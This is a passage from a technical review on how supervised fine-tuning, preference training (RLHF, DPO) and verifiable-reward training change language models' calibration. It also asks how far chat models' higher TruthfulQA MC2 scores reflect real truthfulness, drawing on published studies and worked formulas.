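Confidence can also depend on whether the chat template attributes an answer to the model or the user. The researchers asked each model whether an answer was correct, using the same question and answer but placing the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. On average, the models assigned 16 points more probability to "true" when the answer appeared as their own, and their ECE was about 10 points higher. A chat model's calibration figure therefore depends on how the prompt is arranged as well as on the model.

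### Which stage of training is responsible?

Most of these comparisons include only a base model and a finished chat model, so they can show that calibration got worse, but not how much of the loss came from SFT and how much from preference fine-tuning. Two studies measured the stages separately, and their results seem to conflict.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues started from the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. For SFT, they used Alpaca, whose instructions and responses came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration on the next token of ordinary text, on the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and on the answer letters of MMLU.

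SFT generally made calibration worse on all three tasks. Alpaca did more harm than the same amount of OpenAssistant data, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Alpaca's repetitive content. Longer fine-tuning usually did more harm, whereas more pretraining mostly improved calibration in their tests of Pythia, a family of base models with public checkpoints. SFT did help at first on MMLU, where the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data and only later became worse. The researchers suggest that the early improvement came from the model getting better at following instructions. That would fit He and colleagues' finding that some of a base model's error comes from the answer format.

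Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model that had completed three passes through Alpaca. ECE did not rise significantly, even with further RLHF training. They conclude that RLHF may not harm calibration further once a model has been instruction-tuned.

This is weaker evidence in favour of RLHF than it first appears. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They had already found that SFT with LoRA damaged calibration much less than SFT on all the weights, so the mild result for RLHF could come from LoRA. The preference data were also unusual, because GPT-4, rather than people, had ranked the responses. Finally, RLHF started from the model that SFT had damaged most, which may have left less room for further damage.

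He et al. based their finding that confidence rose at every stage on a similar comparison. For the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, they used public checkpoints from AlpacaFarm, a project for studying preference training. One had been through SFT only, and the other had continued from it with PPO on human preferences. For Llama 2, they tested only the SFT stage, which they ran themselves.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns confidence and the other ECE. If PPO raised both confidence and accuracy by three points, an overconfident model's ECE would hardly change. Differences in training data and in the use of LoRA could also explain why only one team saw an effect.

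| Study | Comparison | Source of confidence | Separates preference training from SFT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 before and after post-training | Answer letters | No |
| He and colleagues | Llama and Llama 2 against chat versions | Answer letters | In one small test, at 7B |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 70B against chat version | Log-probabilities of answers | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 7B after each stage | Single tokens | Yes, but with LoRA |
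| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Six base and chat pairs | Answer letters | No |

The evidence that SFT harms calibration is stronger than the evidence that preference training does. It comes from Zhu and colleagues' experiments and from Vicuna, which had no preference training and was still worse calibrated than Llama. The evidence against preference training depends on one pair of checkpoints for which confidence is known to have risen. Both direct tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and both used PPO, so neither measured the effect of DPO. We can be fairly confident that models are usually worse calibrated after preference fine-tuning than before any fine-tuning. It is still unknown how much of that loss preference fine-tuning itself causes, and OpenAI's plots can't settle this because they show only the pre-trained and final models.

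### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Many recent chat models have also been trained with a reward for correct answers, which complicates the question further. The experiments in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* suggest that this training worsens calibration.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, using GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, they tested the model on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. By the end of training, the model was almost equally confident in all its answers, so its confidence was little help in telling which ones were right.

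The paper also reports a version of ECE that includes only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary ECE can fall during this training because the model gets more answers right, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. The restricted version rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This increase is modest relative to the starting value because Qwen3-8B was a finished chat model and already very overconfident on these problems.

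Training can improve reasoning without this loss of calibration. The researchers designed a variant of GRPO in which the model states its confidence after its answer and receives separate rewards for the answer and the stated confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this variant matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B. But the improvement is in the confidence the model writes down, so it doesn't show that the probabilities of the answer tokens, which MC2 uses, became better calibrated.

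These results also affect how we should read comparisons between newer base and chat models. If a chat model has been through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, any of the three could have caused a difference between it and its base model.

### From answer letters to whole sentences

Almost all of this evidence comes from single tokens, usually answer letters, not from the whole sentences that MC2 scores. He et al. included TruthfulQA among their seven tasks, but they printed the options beside letters there too, so their TruthfulQA result is not a result about MC2.

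The two methods differ in ways that could matter. A letter test shows the model all the candidate answers at once, so the model can compare them before it answers, which it can't do in MC2. The probability of a letter mostly reflects which answer the model selects, while the probability of a sentence also depends on its length, its style and how common its words are. Fine-tuning changes style a great deal, so a chat model that has learned to give long, careful replies may assign every short reference answer a lower probability than its base model did, and by different amounts for different answers. Measuring the probability of one letter doesn't show how these changes add up over ten or twelve tokens.

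The closest evidence comes from *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024), which tested seven pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, HellaSwag, a medical exam, school science questions and PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. The prompts included no worked examples, and all tests ran in the lm-evaluation-harness.

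For each pair, the researchers calculated confidence in three ways:

- adding up the token scores of each complete answer, which closely resembles the calculation in MC2;
- taking only the lowest token score in each answer, to reduce the influence of wording that several answers share;
- reading the probability of the answer's letter.

They also measured error with the usual ECE on the top answer and with static calibration error (SCE), which averages the gap between probability and accuracy over every option, including those the model ranks low.

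The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a model answers four-option questions. Its top answer is right 60% of the time, and each of the other three is right 13.3% of the time. Before fine-tuning, it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the top answer and 0.2 to each of the others. After fine-tuning, it assigns 0.7 to the top answer and 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 to the others.

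| | Top answer's probability | Probabilities of the others | ECE on top answer | Average error over all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The model's confidence in its top answer was 0.20 too low and is now 0.10 too high, so the ECE for the top answer has halved. But the model now gives two of the options probabilities near zero, although each is correct about one time in eight, so the error over all options has risen.

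Oh and Hwang found cases of this kind in real models. When they added up the scores of whole answers, ECE fell after fine-tuning for some model-task pairs, including OLMo 7B and Qwen2 72B on HellaSwag and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. In the same cases, SCE rose or barely changed. With the lowest-token method, SCE also fell slightly in four cases. The relative decreases were 1% for Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, 3% for the same model on PIQA, and about 6% for Mistral 7B on each of those tasks. With answer letters, SCE rose for every model on every task.

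Oh and Hwang regard letters combined with SCE as the strictest test, because letters remove the overlap in wording between answers and SCE takes every option into account. They conclude from this test that fine-tuning consistently harms calibration. For interpreting MC2, however, the whole-answer results are more relevant than the letter results, even if letters give a cleaner measurement of what the model knows. SCE is the more relevant of the two error measures, because MC2 also depends on the probability of every listed answer.

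With whole answers and SCE, calibration still gets worse or stays about the same after fine-tuning. The direction of the change found with letters therefore seems to carry over to whole answers, but its size probably does not, since Oh and Hwang report a much larger change when they switched to a different way of reading confidence. It would be a mistake to assume from the 13-point increase in the six newer pairs, or the tenfold increase in GPT-4, that sentence probabilities shifted as much.

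The study has limits as evidence about MC2. Each question has one correct answer, so it doesn't test what happens when a model divides its probability among several paraphrases of a true claim. The false options are ordinary wrong answers, not common myths. The study compares only end points. It also uses no worked examples, and He and colleagues found base models least calibrated in that condition, so the damage from fine-tuning could look smaller than it is.

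A direct test would calculate each TruthfulQA reference answer's share of the probability before fine-tuning, after SFT and after preference training, and then check how often answers with a given share are true. None of these studies did this.

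## Why does preference fine-tuning distort a model's probabilities?

Neither RLHF nor DPO rewards a model for good calibration. Even a model that perfectly optimized the RLHF objective would have distorted probabilities, and a short formula gives the size of the distortion.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Let x be a prompt and y a response. The reference model gives the response a probability π_ref(y|x), and the model in training gives it π(y|x). The reward model's score for the response is r(x, y). RLHF maximises the average of the following quantity over the model's own responses:

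r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model follows the formula introduced earlier for DPO:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Training can't change Z(x), so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which means that π equals π\*.

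Z(x) cancels when we compare a true answer t with a false answer f:

new log-odds of t over f = old log-odds + (r(x, t) − r(x, f)) ÷ β

The log-odds therefore shift by the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives the true answer a share of 0.4 and the false one 0.6, so the log-odds are −0.41. With a reward gap of 1 in favour of the true answer and β = 0.5, the log-odds rise by 2, to 1.59, and the true answer's share becomes 0.83.

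The result depends heavily on β. The share would be 0.64 with β = 1 and 0.9999 with β = 0.1. The reward gap is the same in each case and means that a labeller would prefer the true answer about 73% of the time. A moderate preference among labellers can therefore become near certainty in the model, and the final probability reflects a training setting as well as the evidence for the answer.

This concentration comes from the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen,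 Prakash and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak or when correct answers all earn the same reward. The formula helps explain the case of equal rewards, because two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so training doesn't even them out.

### Rewards for truth, typicality and style

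A reward model is fitted to human judgements of whole responses, and those judgements mix several qualities. The table applies three simple rewards to the invented Disney list used earlier to explain MC2, with β = 0.5. The truth reward gives 1 to each true answer. The typicality reward is half an answer's log-probability under the reference model. The style reward gives 1 to any answer longer than one word.

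| Reference answer | Label | Share before | Truth reward | Typicality reward | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremated after his death | True | 0.256 | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.644 |
| Interred in Forest Lawn | True | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| Frozen | False | 0.696 | 0.244 | 0.879 | 0.237 |
| Buried under Disneyland | False | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| **All true answers** | | **0.29** | **0.75** | **0.12** | **0.73** |

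Rewarding truth makes a true answer the most probable. Rewarding typicality has the same effect as halving the temperature: it preserves the order of the answers but lowers the score here, because the most probable answer is a myth. The style reward raises the score almost as much as the truth reward and ranks the same answer first, although it contains no information about truth. If labellers preferred one-word answers instead, a reward of the same size would lower the score to 0.05. A score based only on ranking would not distinguish the truth reward from the style reward either.

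There is direct evidence for the typicality reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from findings in psychology that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, of which factual truth is only one part, and α measures how much raters favour typical text. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

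π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β)

Among equally useful answers, the exponent acts like the scaling factor k in the earlier analysis of MC2, with k = 1 + α/β. Any positive α sharpens the distribution, and a weaker penalty (a smaller β) sharpens it further.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the response with the higher per-token probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other preference datasets, the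 preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. These datasets are weaker evidence of a human bias because they mostly had no separate correctness ratings, and GPT-4 rather than people judged one of them.

We can't tell from the HelpSteer estimates how much MC2 should sharpen, because they use the average log-probability per token and MC2 uses the total. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 straight into the formula would give k = 6.7. But if the reward depends on the average per token, k would be 1.57 for ten-token answers.

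The ranking of two answers can even reverse when their lengths differ. For example, one answer might have ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and another might have two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Under the same assumptions, the long answer's share rises from 0.35 to 0.94 because its tokens are more probable on average, even though the whole answer is initially less probable. The comparison with temperature also assumes that the reference model is the base model, but RLHF usually starts from an SFT model.

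Reward models can also favour responses that state high confidence, even when those responses are worse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding random confidence scores, such as "Confidence: 9", to responses in RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. When the same preferred response was given a high score and a low score, a reward model called ArmoRM favoured the high-score version in 2,884 cases and the low-score version in 89. For rejected responses, the split was 2,598 to 374. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response had the low one, ArmoRM favoured the rejected response 59% of the time, compared with 8% without the scores. Tulu-2-DPO, a DPO model that can also act as a reward model, had a much weaker bias, favouring the high score in about 60% of pairs that differed only in the score.

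### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for an extreme result of the same formula, in which the model almost completely disregards minority preferences. They consider two responses and β = 1. If p_ref is the reference model's share for one response and p_reward is the share of labellers who prefer it, the trained model's share is

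p_ref × p_reward ÷ (p_ref × p_reward + (1 − p_ref) × (1 − p_reward))

If the reference model gives one of two responses 0.9 of their combined probability and 70% of labellers prefer that response, its share after training is 0.95. If the reference model gives it 0.99 and only 30% of labellers prefer it, its share after training is still 0.98. The trained model matches the labellers only if the reference model gave the two responses equal probability. Xiao and colleagues stress that a perfect reward model would not remove this bias, and that stopping training early reduces it but can't eliminate it, because the training target is biased.

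The researchers tested how often reference models have such extreme preferences by generating two random responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's share for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. MC2 also compares whole strings, so its lists can have the same problem.

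Xiao and colleagues also designed an alternative that replaces the KL penalty with a reward for diverse responses. On its own, this reward made OPT-1.3B produce meaningless text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so lower values usually mean more natural text. To prevent this, they kept the reference model's influence for responses to which that model assigns very low probability. This version reduced the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

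The target in these experiments is agreement with labellers, which isn't the same as calibration. An answer that 70% of labellers prefer doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being true. The experiments do show that the reference model's probabilities can dominate the result even when the reward model ranks the answers differently.

### How DPO moves probability

In theory DPO has the same optimum, but training on a finite set of pairs may not reach it. The loss only compares the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't determine whether their probabilities both rise or both fall, or which other responses gain the probability they lose.

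*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, after DPO, an SFT model assigned lower average log-probability to both the preferred and the rejected responses in held-out test data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that when preferred and rejected responses together lose probability, responses outside the training data must gain it, and reports an experiment that confirms this shift.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can move probability to the model's most probable output even when that output is not the preferred one. In the paper's experiment, DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the output that had been most probable after SFT.

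Training against one token can sharpen the whole distribution. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training can adjust their logits directly. A gradient step against the least probable token lowers its logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The middle token loses probability even though its logit rose, because the top token's logit rose more.

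Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed this "squeezing effect" to explain why preferred responses lose probability under DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) disputes that explanation and proves that a preferred response can't lose probability in the linear setting Ren and Sutherland analysed. In the example above, if the middle token is preferred and the least probable one is rejected, DPO raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, and the side effects on the top token's logit cancel. The preferred token's probability rises to 0.56. The side effects cancel only if the same text precedes both tokens, so squeezing may still concentrate probability in contexts that occur only in the rejected response.

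*Unintentional Unalignment* attributes the preferred responses' loss of probability to similarity between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair made the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable, while unrelated responses hardly changed. Many such side effects overlap in a large dataset, and the paper suggests this may be how preferred responses lose probability.

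In severe cases the model's text breaks down. *ECHO* (2026) traces one such failure to a shift in the model's final internal state that is nearly the same at every position and in both the preferred and rejected responses. The shift makes some tokens more likely everywhere, but the loss barely penalises it because it affects both responses alike. Once it makes one token more likely than those the base model would otherwise predict, generation can collapse. Penalising the shift prevented collapse for up to three times the original training budget. Across the paper's training runs, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to get lower ratings from an external judge (correlation −0.78).

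These shifts change MC2 only if they affect the reference answers unequally. A true answer that resembles a rejected response in the training data could lose more probability than a myth that resembles nothing in that data. MC2 would then fall for a reason largely unrelated to the factual knowledge encoded in the model.

### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

The evidence so far concerns which responses gain probability. He and colleagues ask what kind of uncertainty fine-tuning removes, and separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to present it. If F is the format of a response y, then

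p(y|x) = p(y|x, F) × p(F|x)

Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of starting its reply with an answer letter and, when it does, a 70% chance of choosing A. The probability of A is 14%. Worked examples that raise the chance of starting with a letter to 98% would raise the probability of A to 69%, even though the chance of choosing A when the reply starts with a letter is still 70%. Ideally, fine-tuning would also change only the format.

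To test whether this is possible, He and colleagues fine-tuned the original 13-billion-parameter Llama on QQP, a simple task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Answers had the form "(A)", so the opening bracket represented the format and the letter represented the answer. They trained one version on only the bracket, one on only the letter and one on both, using LoRA to limit overfitting, and tested all three on MMLU.

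Without worked examples, the version trained only on the bracket had about the same accuracy, calibration error and confidence as the base model had with five examples. The other two versions were overconfident. This is good evidence that a model can learn a new format without losing its calibration, and that training on the answers can cause that loss.

He et al. explain the result by saying that each training example presents one answer as certain, which pushes the model towards certainty. That can't be the full explanation, because pretraining text also gives only one next token at each position, yet pretraining produces well-calibrated models. The model probably also became confident on an easy task and carried that confidence over to a harder one, although the experiment doesn't test this.

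The experiment also didn't fully separate format from answer, because training only on the bracket changed the probabilities of the letters, and vice versa. It used SFT on a narrow task, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference fine-tuning. He et al. argue that preference training should have a similar effect, because a preference records only which response is better and therefore mixes format with correctness.

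MC2 also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. TruthfulQA's answer lists contain short fragments, full sentences and "I have no comment", and the score can't separate a change in preferred format from a change in which answers the model treats as true.

### Saying an answer and believing it

When the GPT-4 report appeared, some readers objected that the post-trained model's poor calibration was neither surprising nor necessarily harmful. If a model estimates an 80% chance that the answer is A, a user wants it to answer A every time, not 80% of the time. On this view, a chat model's probabilities are a policy for choosing what to say and needn't match its estimates of what is true, so poor calibration needn't mean that the model has lost any knowledge.

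The KL-penalty formula supports this argument. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives one of two answers a probability p, and training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. The model can't tell the questions it has right from those it has wrong, so the expected reward gap between the answers is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The optimum is

new log-odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) ÷ β

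With β = 0.1, a belief of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.92 and a belief of 0.8 becomes 0.9994. The model is badly overconfident, even though the reward was always accurate and never favoured style or typical wording. But each belief still produces a different probability, so someone who knew the formula could recover the original belief. If training had instead scored the model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, the model would have scored best by keeping them equal to its beliefs.

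Real models keep some of the information. A higher temperature can correct part of the error, and Tian and colleagues found that, for closed chat models, probabilities stated in words were usually better calibrated than those estimated from sampled answers. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a similar contrast for distributions over many options. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it kept returning the same few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked for several states with probabilities and averaged ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

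*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested chat models on questions from the World Values Survey. It compared the probabilities of the answer letters with the percentages the models wrote when asked to predict a group's opinions. The letter probabilities were far too concentrated. Their average entropy, which is higher for flatter distributions, was 0.17 to 0.51 across three models, compared with 0.77 for the human answers and 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages. The written percentages also matched the human distributions better overall.

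However, the two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of the questions, so the written percentages aren't just a flatter version of the letter probabilities. Opinion surveys also have no correct answers. A model can accurately estimate how a population is divided, or how often writers mention California, without accurately estimating how likely its own factual answers are to be wrong.

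Preference fine-tuning can also distort the confidence a chat model states when asked. Leng and colleagues asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. SFT models gave a range of scores, whereas models trained further with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones. This fits the bias they found in reward models. Compared with ordinary PPO, training Llama3-8B with a corrected reward model reduced its calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

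Poor calibration therefore doesn't prove a loss of knowledge, and this part of the objection is correct. But a uniform change of policy can't explain all the evidence, since Tian and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B suggest that more than the size of the confidence values changed.

A base model's probabilities estimate what a writer would put next, which on TruthfulQA's questions may be a popular myth, so they don't directly measure the model's beliefs either. Comparing a base model's MC2 score with a chat model's therefore means comparing predictions about text with a policy for answering, and either can change while the model's knowledge stays the same.

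## When a chat model scores higher, how much of the gain is truthfulness?

A chat model can outscore its base model on TruthfulQA because it ranks truths above myths more often, because its probabilities are sharper, or because its style has moved closer to the wording of the true reference answers. Published results give good reason to believe that truthfulness does improve, but they rarely include enough detail to measure by how much.

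### The case that the gain is real

In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model did much better. New knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain from RLHF, since the base and RLHF models did equally well on exam questions.

OpenAI measured accuracy. In the two examples it prints, GPT-4 chooses one answer from a short list. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, it picks "yes" over two wordings of the proverb. Asked for the surname of an American guitarist named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it picks Presley, but the right answer is Perkins. If accuracy has its usual meaning here, uniform sharpening could not have produced the gain.

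However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the model may have learned some of the answers directly. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was given all the options together. If it was, it could have scored well by avoiding options that repeat each other, since several false answers are often paraphrases of one myth. That strategy would work on both the dog question and the Elvis question, but GPT-4 still chose one of the three false options on the Elvis question, all of which name Presley.

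*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, claims more broadly that base models score substantially below chat models with the same performance on standard capability tests such as MMLU and MATH. Comparing models of equal capability matters because TruthfulQA depends on background knowledge as well as on what the paper calls truthful orientation, so chat models might otherwise lead only because they know more. The paper concludes that post-training substantially improves truthful orientation.

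They give no figures for this claim and do not say which TruthfulQA score it is based on. If that score is MC2, matching models by MMLU accuracy would not remove the effect of sharpness, because chat models are usually more confident than base models of similar accuracy. The creators also point out that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, as a target during post-training. A model tuned this way could improve on common misconceptions without becoming more truthful on other subjects.

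### Scores after each stage of training

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest figures for separate training stages. It covers a family of open chat models built on Llama 3.1, each trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and tested after every stage. The table shows the models' MC2 scores alongside their scores on three other tests. PopQA measures recall of facts about little-known people and things, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

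| Model and stage | TruthfulQA (MC2) | PopQA | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 46.8 | 29.3 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| 8B after DPO | 56.1 | 29.3 | 68.7 | 33.5 |
| 8B final | 55.0 | 29.1 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| 70B after SFT | 55.7 | 48.6 | 78.9 | 26.3 |
| 70B after DPO | 67.9 | 46.3 | 83.3 | 49.6 |
| 70B final | 67.6 | 46.5 | 83.1 | 49.8 |

DPO raised MC2 by 9.3 points in the 8B model and 12.2 in the 70B model, and the final stage lowered it slightly in both. Better recall doesn't explain the rise, since PopQA stayed level at 8B and fell at 70B. MMLU rose, but by less than 5 points. A stronger tendency to favour truths over myths would fit these figures, and so would a change in the shape of the probability distribution. The AlpacaEval results show that DPO also changed the models' writing a great deal, which could make some reference answers more probable because of their style.

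The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner than most comparisons between base and chat models, because Lambert and colleagues used the same six worked examples and the same chat template at both stages. The score is probably ordinary MC2, since they explain that they could not run TruthfulQA on their 405-billion-parameter model because the test needs log-probabilities. Their description of the metric leaves some doubt, because they write that the test presents models with the options, and one table labels the score as exact match, which would normally mean checking a written answer.

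The stage results begin with SFT and include no MC1 scores, so they can't show how the base model would have done or whether DPO changed which answer ranked first.

Lambert and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, among other tests, to choose their data and training settings, so some of the gain could come from picking settings that happened to suit it. They kept a second group of tests hidden until the end, but its knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, do not target common misconceptions. Leaked test questions are less of a worry than with GPT-4, since the team checked its training data for overlap with its benchmarks and removed what it found.

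More fine-tuning can lower MC2. The same tests included a Nemotron model, which its developers made by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further. The AlpacaEval score rose from 33.4 to 66.1, but MC2 fell from 66.8 to 62.6.

### Does MC2 move more than MC1?

Sharpening can change MC2 but not MC1, so having both scores for the same model before and after training would help. Hu, He and colleagues (2024) report such pairs for two small models in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, though only for supervised training. The pairs cover Llama 7B before and after SFT on Alpaca, and Llama 2 7B before and after F2, their own method, which trains a model to recall relevant facts and base its answers on them.

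| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 23.62 | 41.21 | 19.33 |
| Llama 7B with Alpaca | 26.93 | 42.97 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.60 | 37.76 | 19.43 |
| Llama 2 7B with F2 | 24.48 | 38.62 | 20.18 |

With Alpaca, MC1 rose by 3.3 points and MC2 by only 1.8. With F2, MC2 rose by 0.9 while MC1 fell by 0.12, which is one question out of 817. Sharpening may have contributed to the F2 result but can't fully explain it, because MC3 also rose and, like MC1, depends only on the order of the answers. F2 also improved Llama 2's ranking of true and false statements on another benchmark, FACTOR, by 2.4 to 2.7 points.

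These changes are much smaller than the differences between laboratories' scores for the same model. Yin and colleagues reported an MC2 of 43.4 for the same Llama 2 base model, 5.6 points above the figure here. Comparing a "before" score from one paper with an "after" score from another could therefore show a gain or a loss several times larger than the effect of the training.

The checkpoint with the best MC1 score can also differ from the one with the best MC2 score, even within a single training run. Hu and colleagues combined several versions of their training with TruthX, a method that edits a model's internal states, and recorded which checkpoint did best on each score. In one run, the best checkpoint for MC1 scored 52.0 on MC1 and 72.0 on MC2, while the best checkpoint for MC2 scored 49.0 and 73.1. A developer who selected by MC2 would have gained 1.1 points on that score but ended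 up with a model that ranked the correct answer first on 25 fewer questions.

### Do judged answers agree?

If a rise in MC2 reflects truthfulness, the model's written answers should improve too. Neither Tülu 3 nor F2 comes with judged answers for the models in these tables, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence supports MC2. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) used language models to judge written answers to TruthfulQA. The judges rated 76.1% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers both truthful and informative, compared with 61.1% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. The MC2 scores from Lambert and colleagues put the two families in the same order, with 63.1 for the same Qwen model and 55.1 for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen did worse than Llama on TriviaQA in one study and on PopQA in the other, so MC2 and the judges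 both seem to measure something other than factual recall.

By contrast, results for DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts a model's layers, suggest that MC2 can rise without the model's answers improving. In an earlier paper on CHAIR, Sun found that DoLa raised the MC2 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by nine points, about as much as DPO did for the smaller Tülu model. When Sun tried seven configurations of DoLa on the same chat model and judged its written answers, they scored between 58% and 60%, compared with about 61% for ordinary decoding. The two implementations of DoLa may differ, and DoLa is not a form of training.

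Judged scores also depend on the judge and its prompt. Sun gave the same 100 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to two judge models. One passed 59% with its default prompt and 83% with a more detailed one, and the other passed 70%. If two papers used different judges for a base model and its chat version, the choice of judge could affect the score difference more than the training did.

A higher rate of truthful answers can also come from caution. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's logits from those of the main model. When Sun strengthened this subtraction, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. A chat model that hedges more than its base model could show the same pattern, so a comparison of the two needs to include both the truthful and the informative shares.

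Sun's table lists about 25% for the original Llama 7B base model and 61.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of chat training. Sun warns against comparing the two scores directly. The models belong to different generations, and the 25% comes from earlier work. That figure is also close to Llama 7B's MC1 score in the F2 study, so it may not be a score for written answers.

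### A study that found a fall

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that fine-tuning made models less truthful. They trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains conversations with a preferred and a rejected response. They first used the preferred responses for SFT, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each resulting model.

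Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the models and both methods, mostly because of SFT. The 25% appears to be a relative decrease, because the paper reports a 31% improvement on an ethics test where the average error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%. If so, a fall from 32% correct to 24% would be a 25% decrease.

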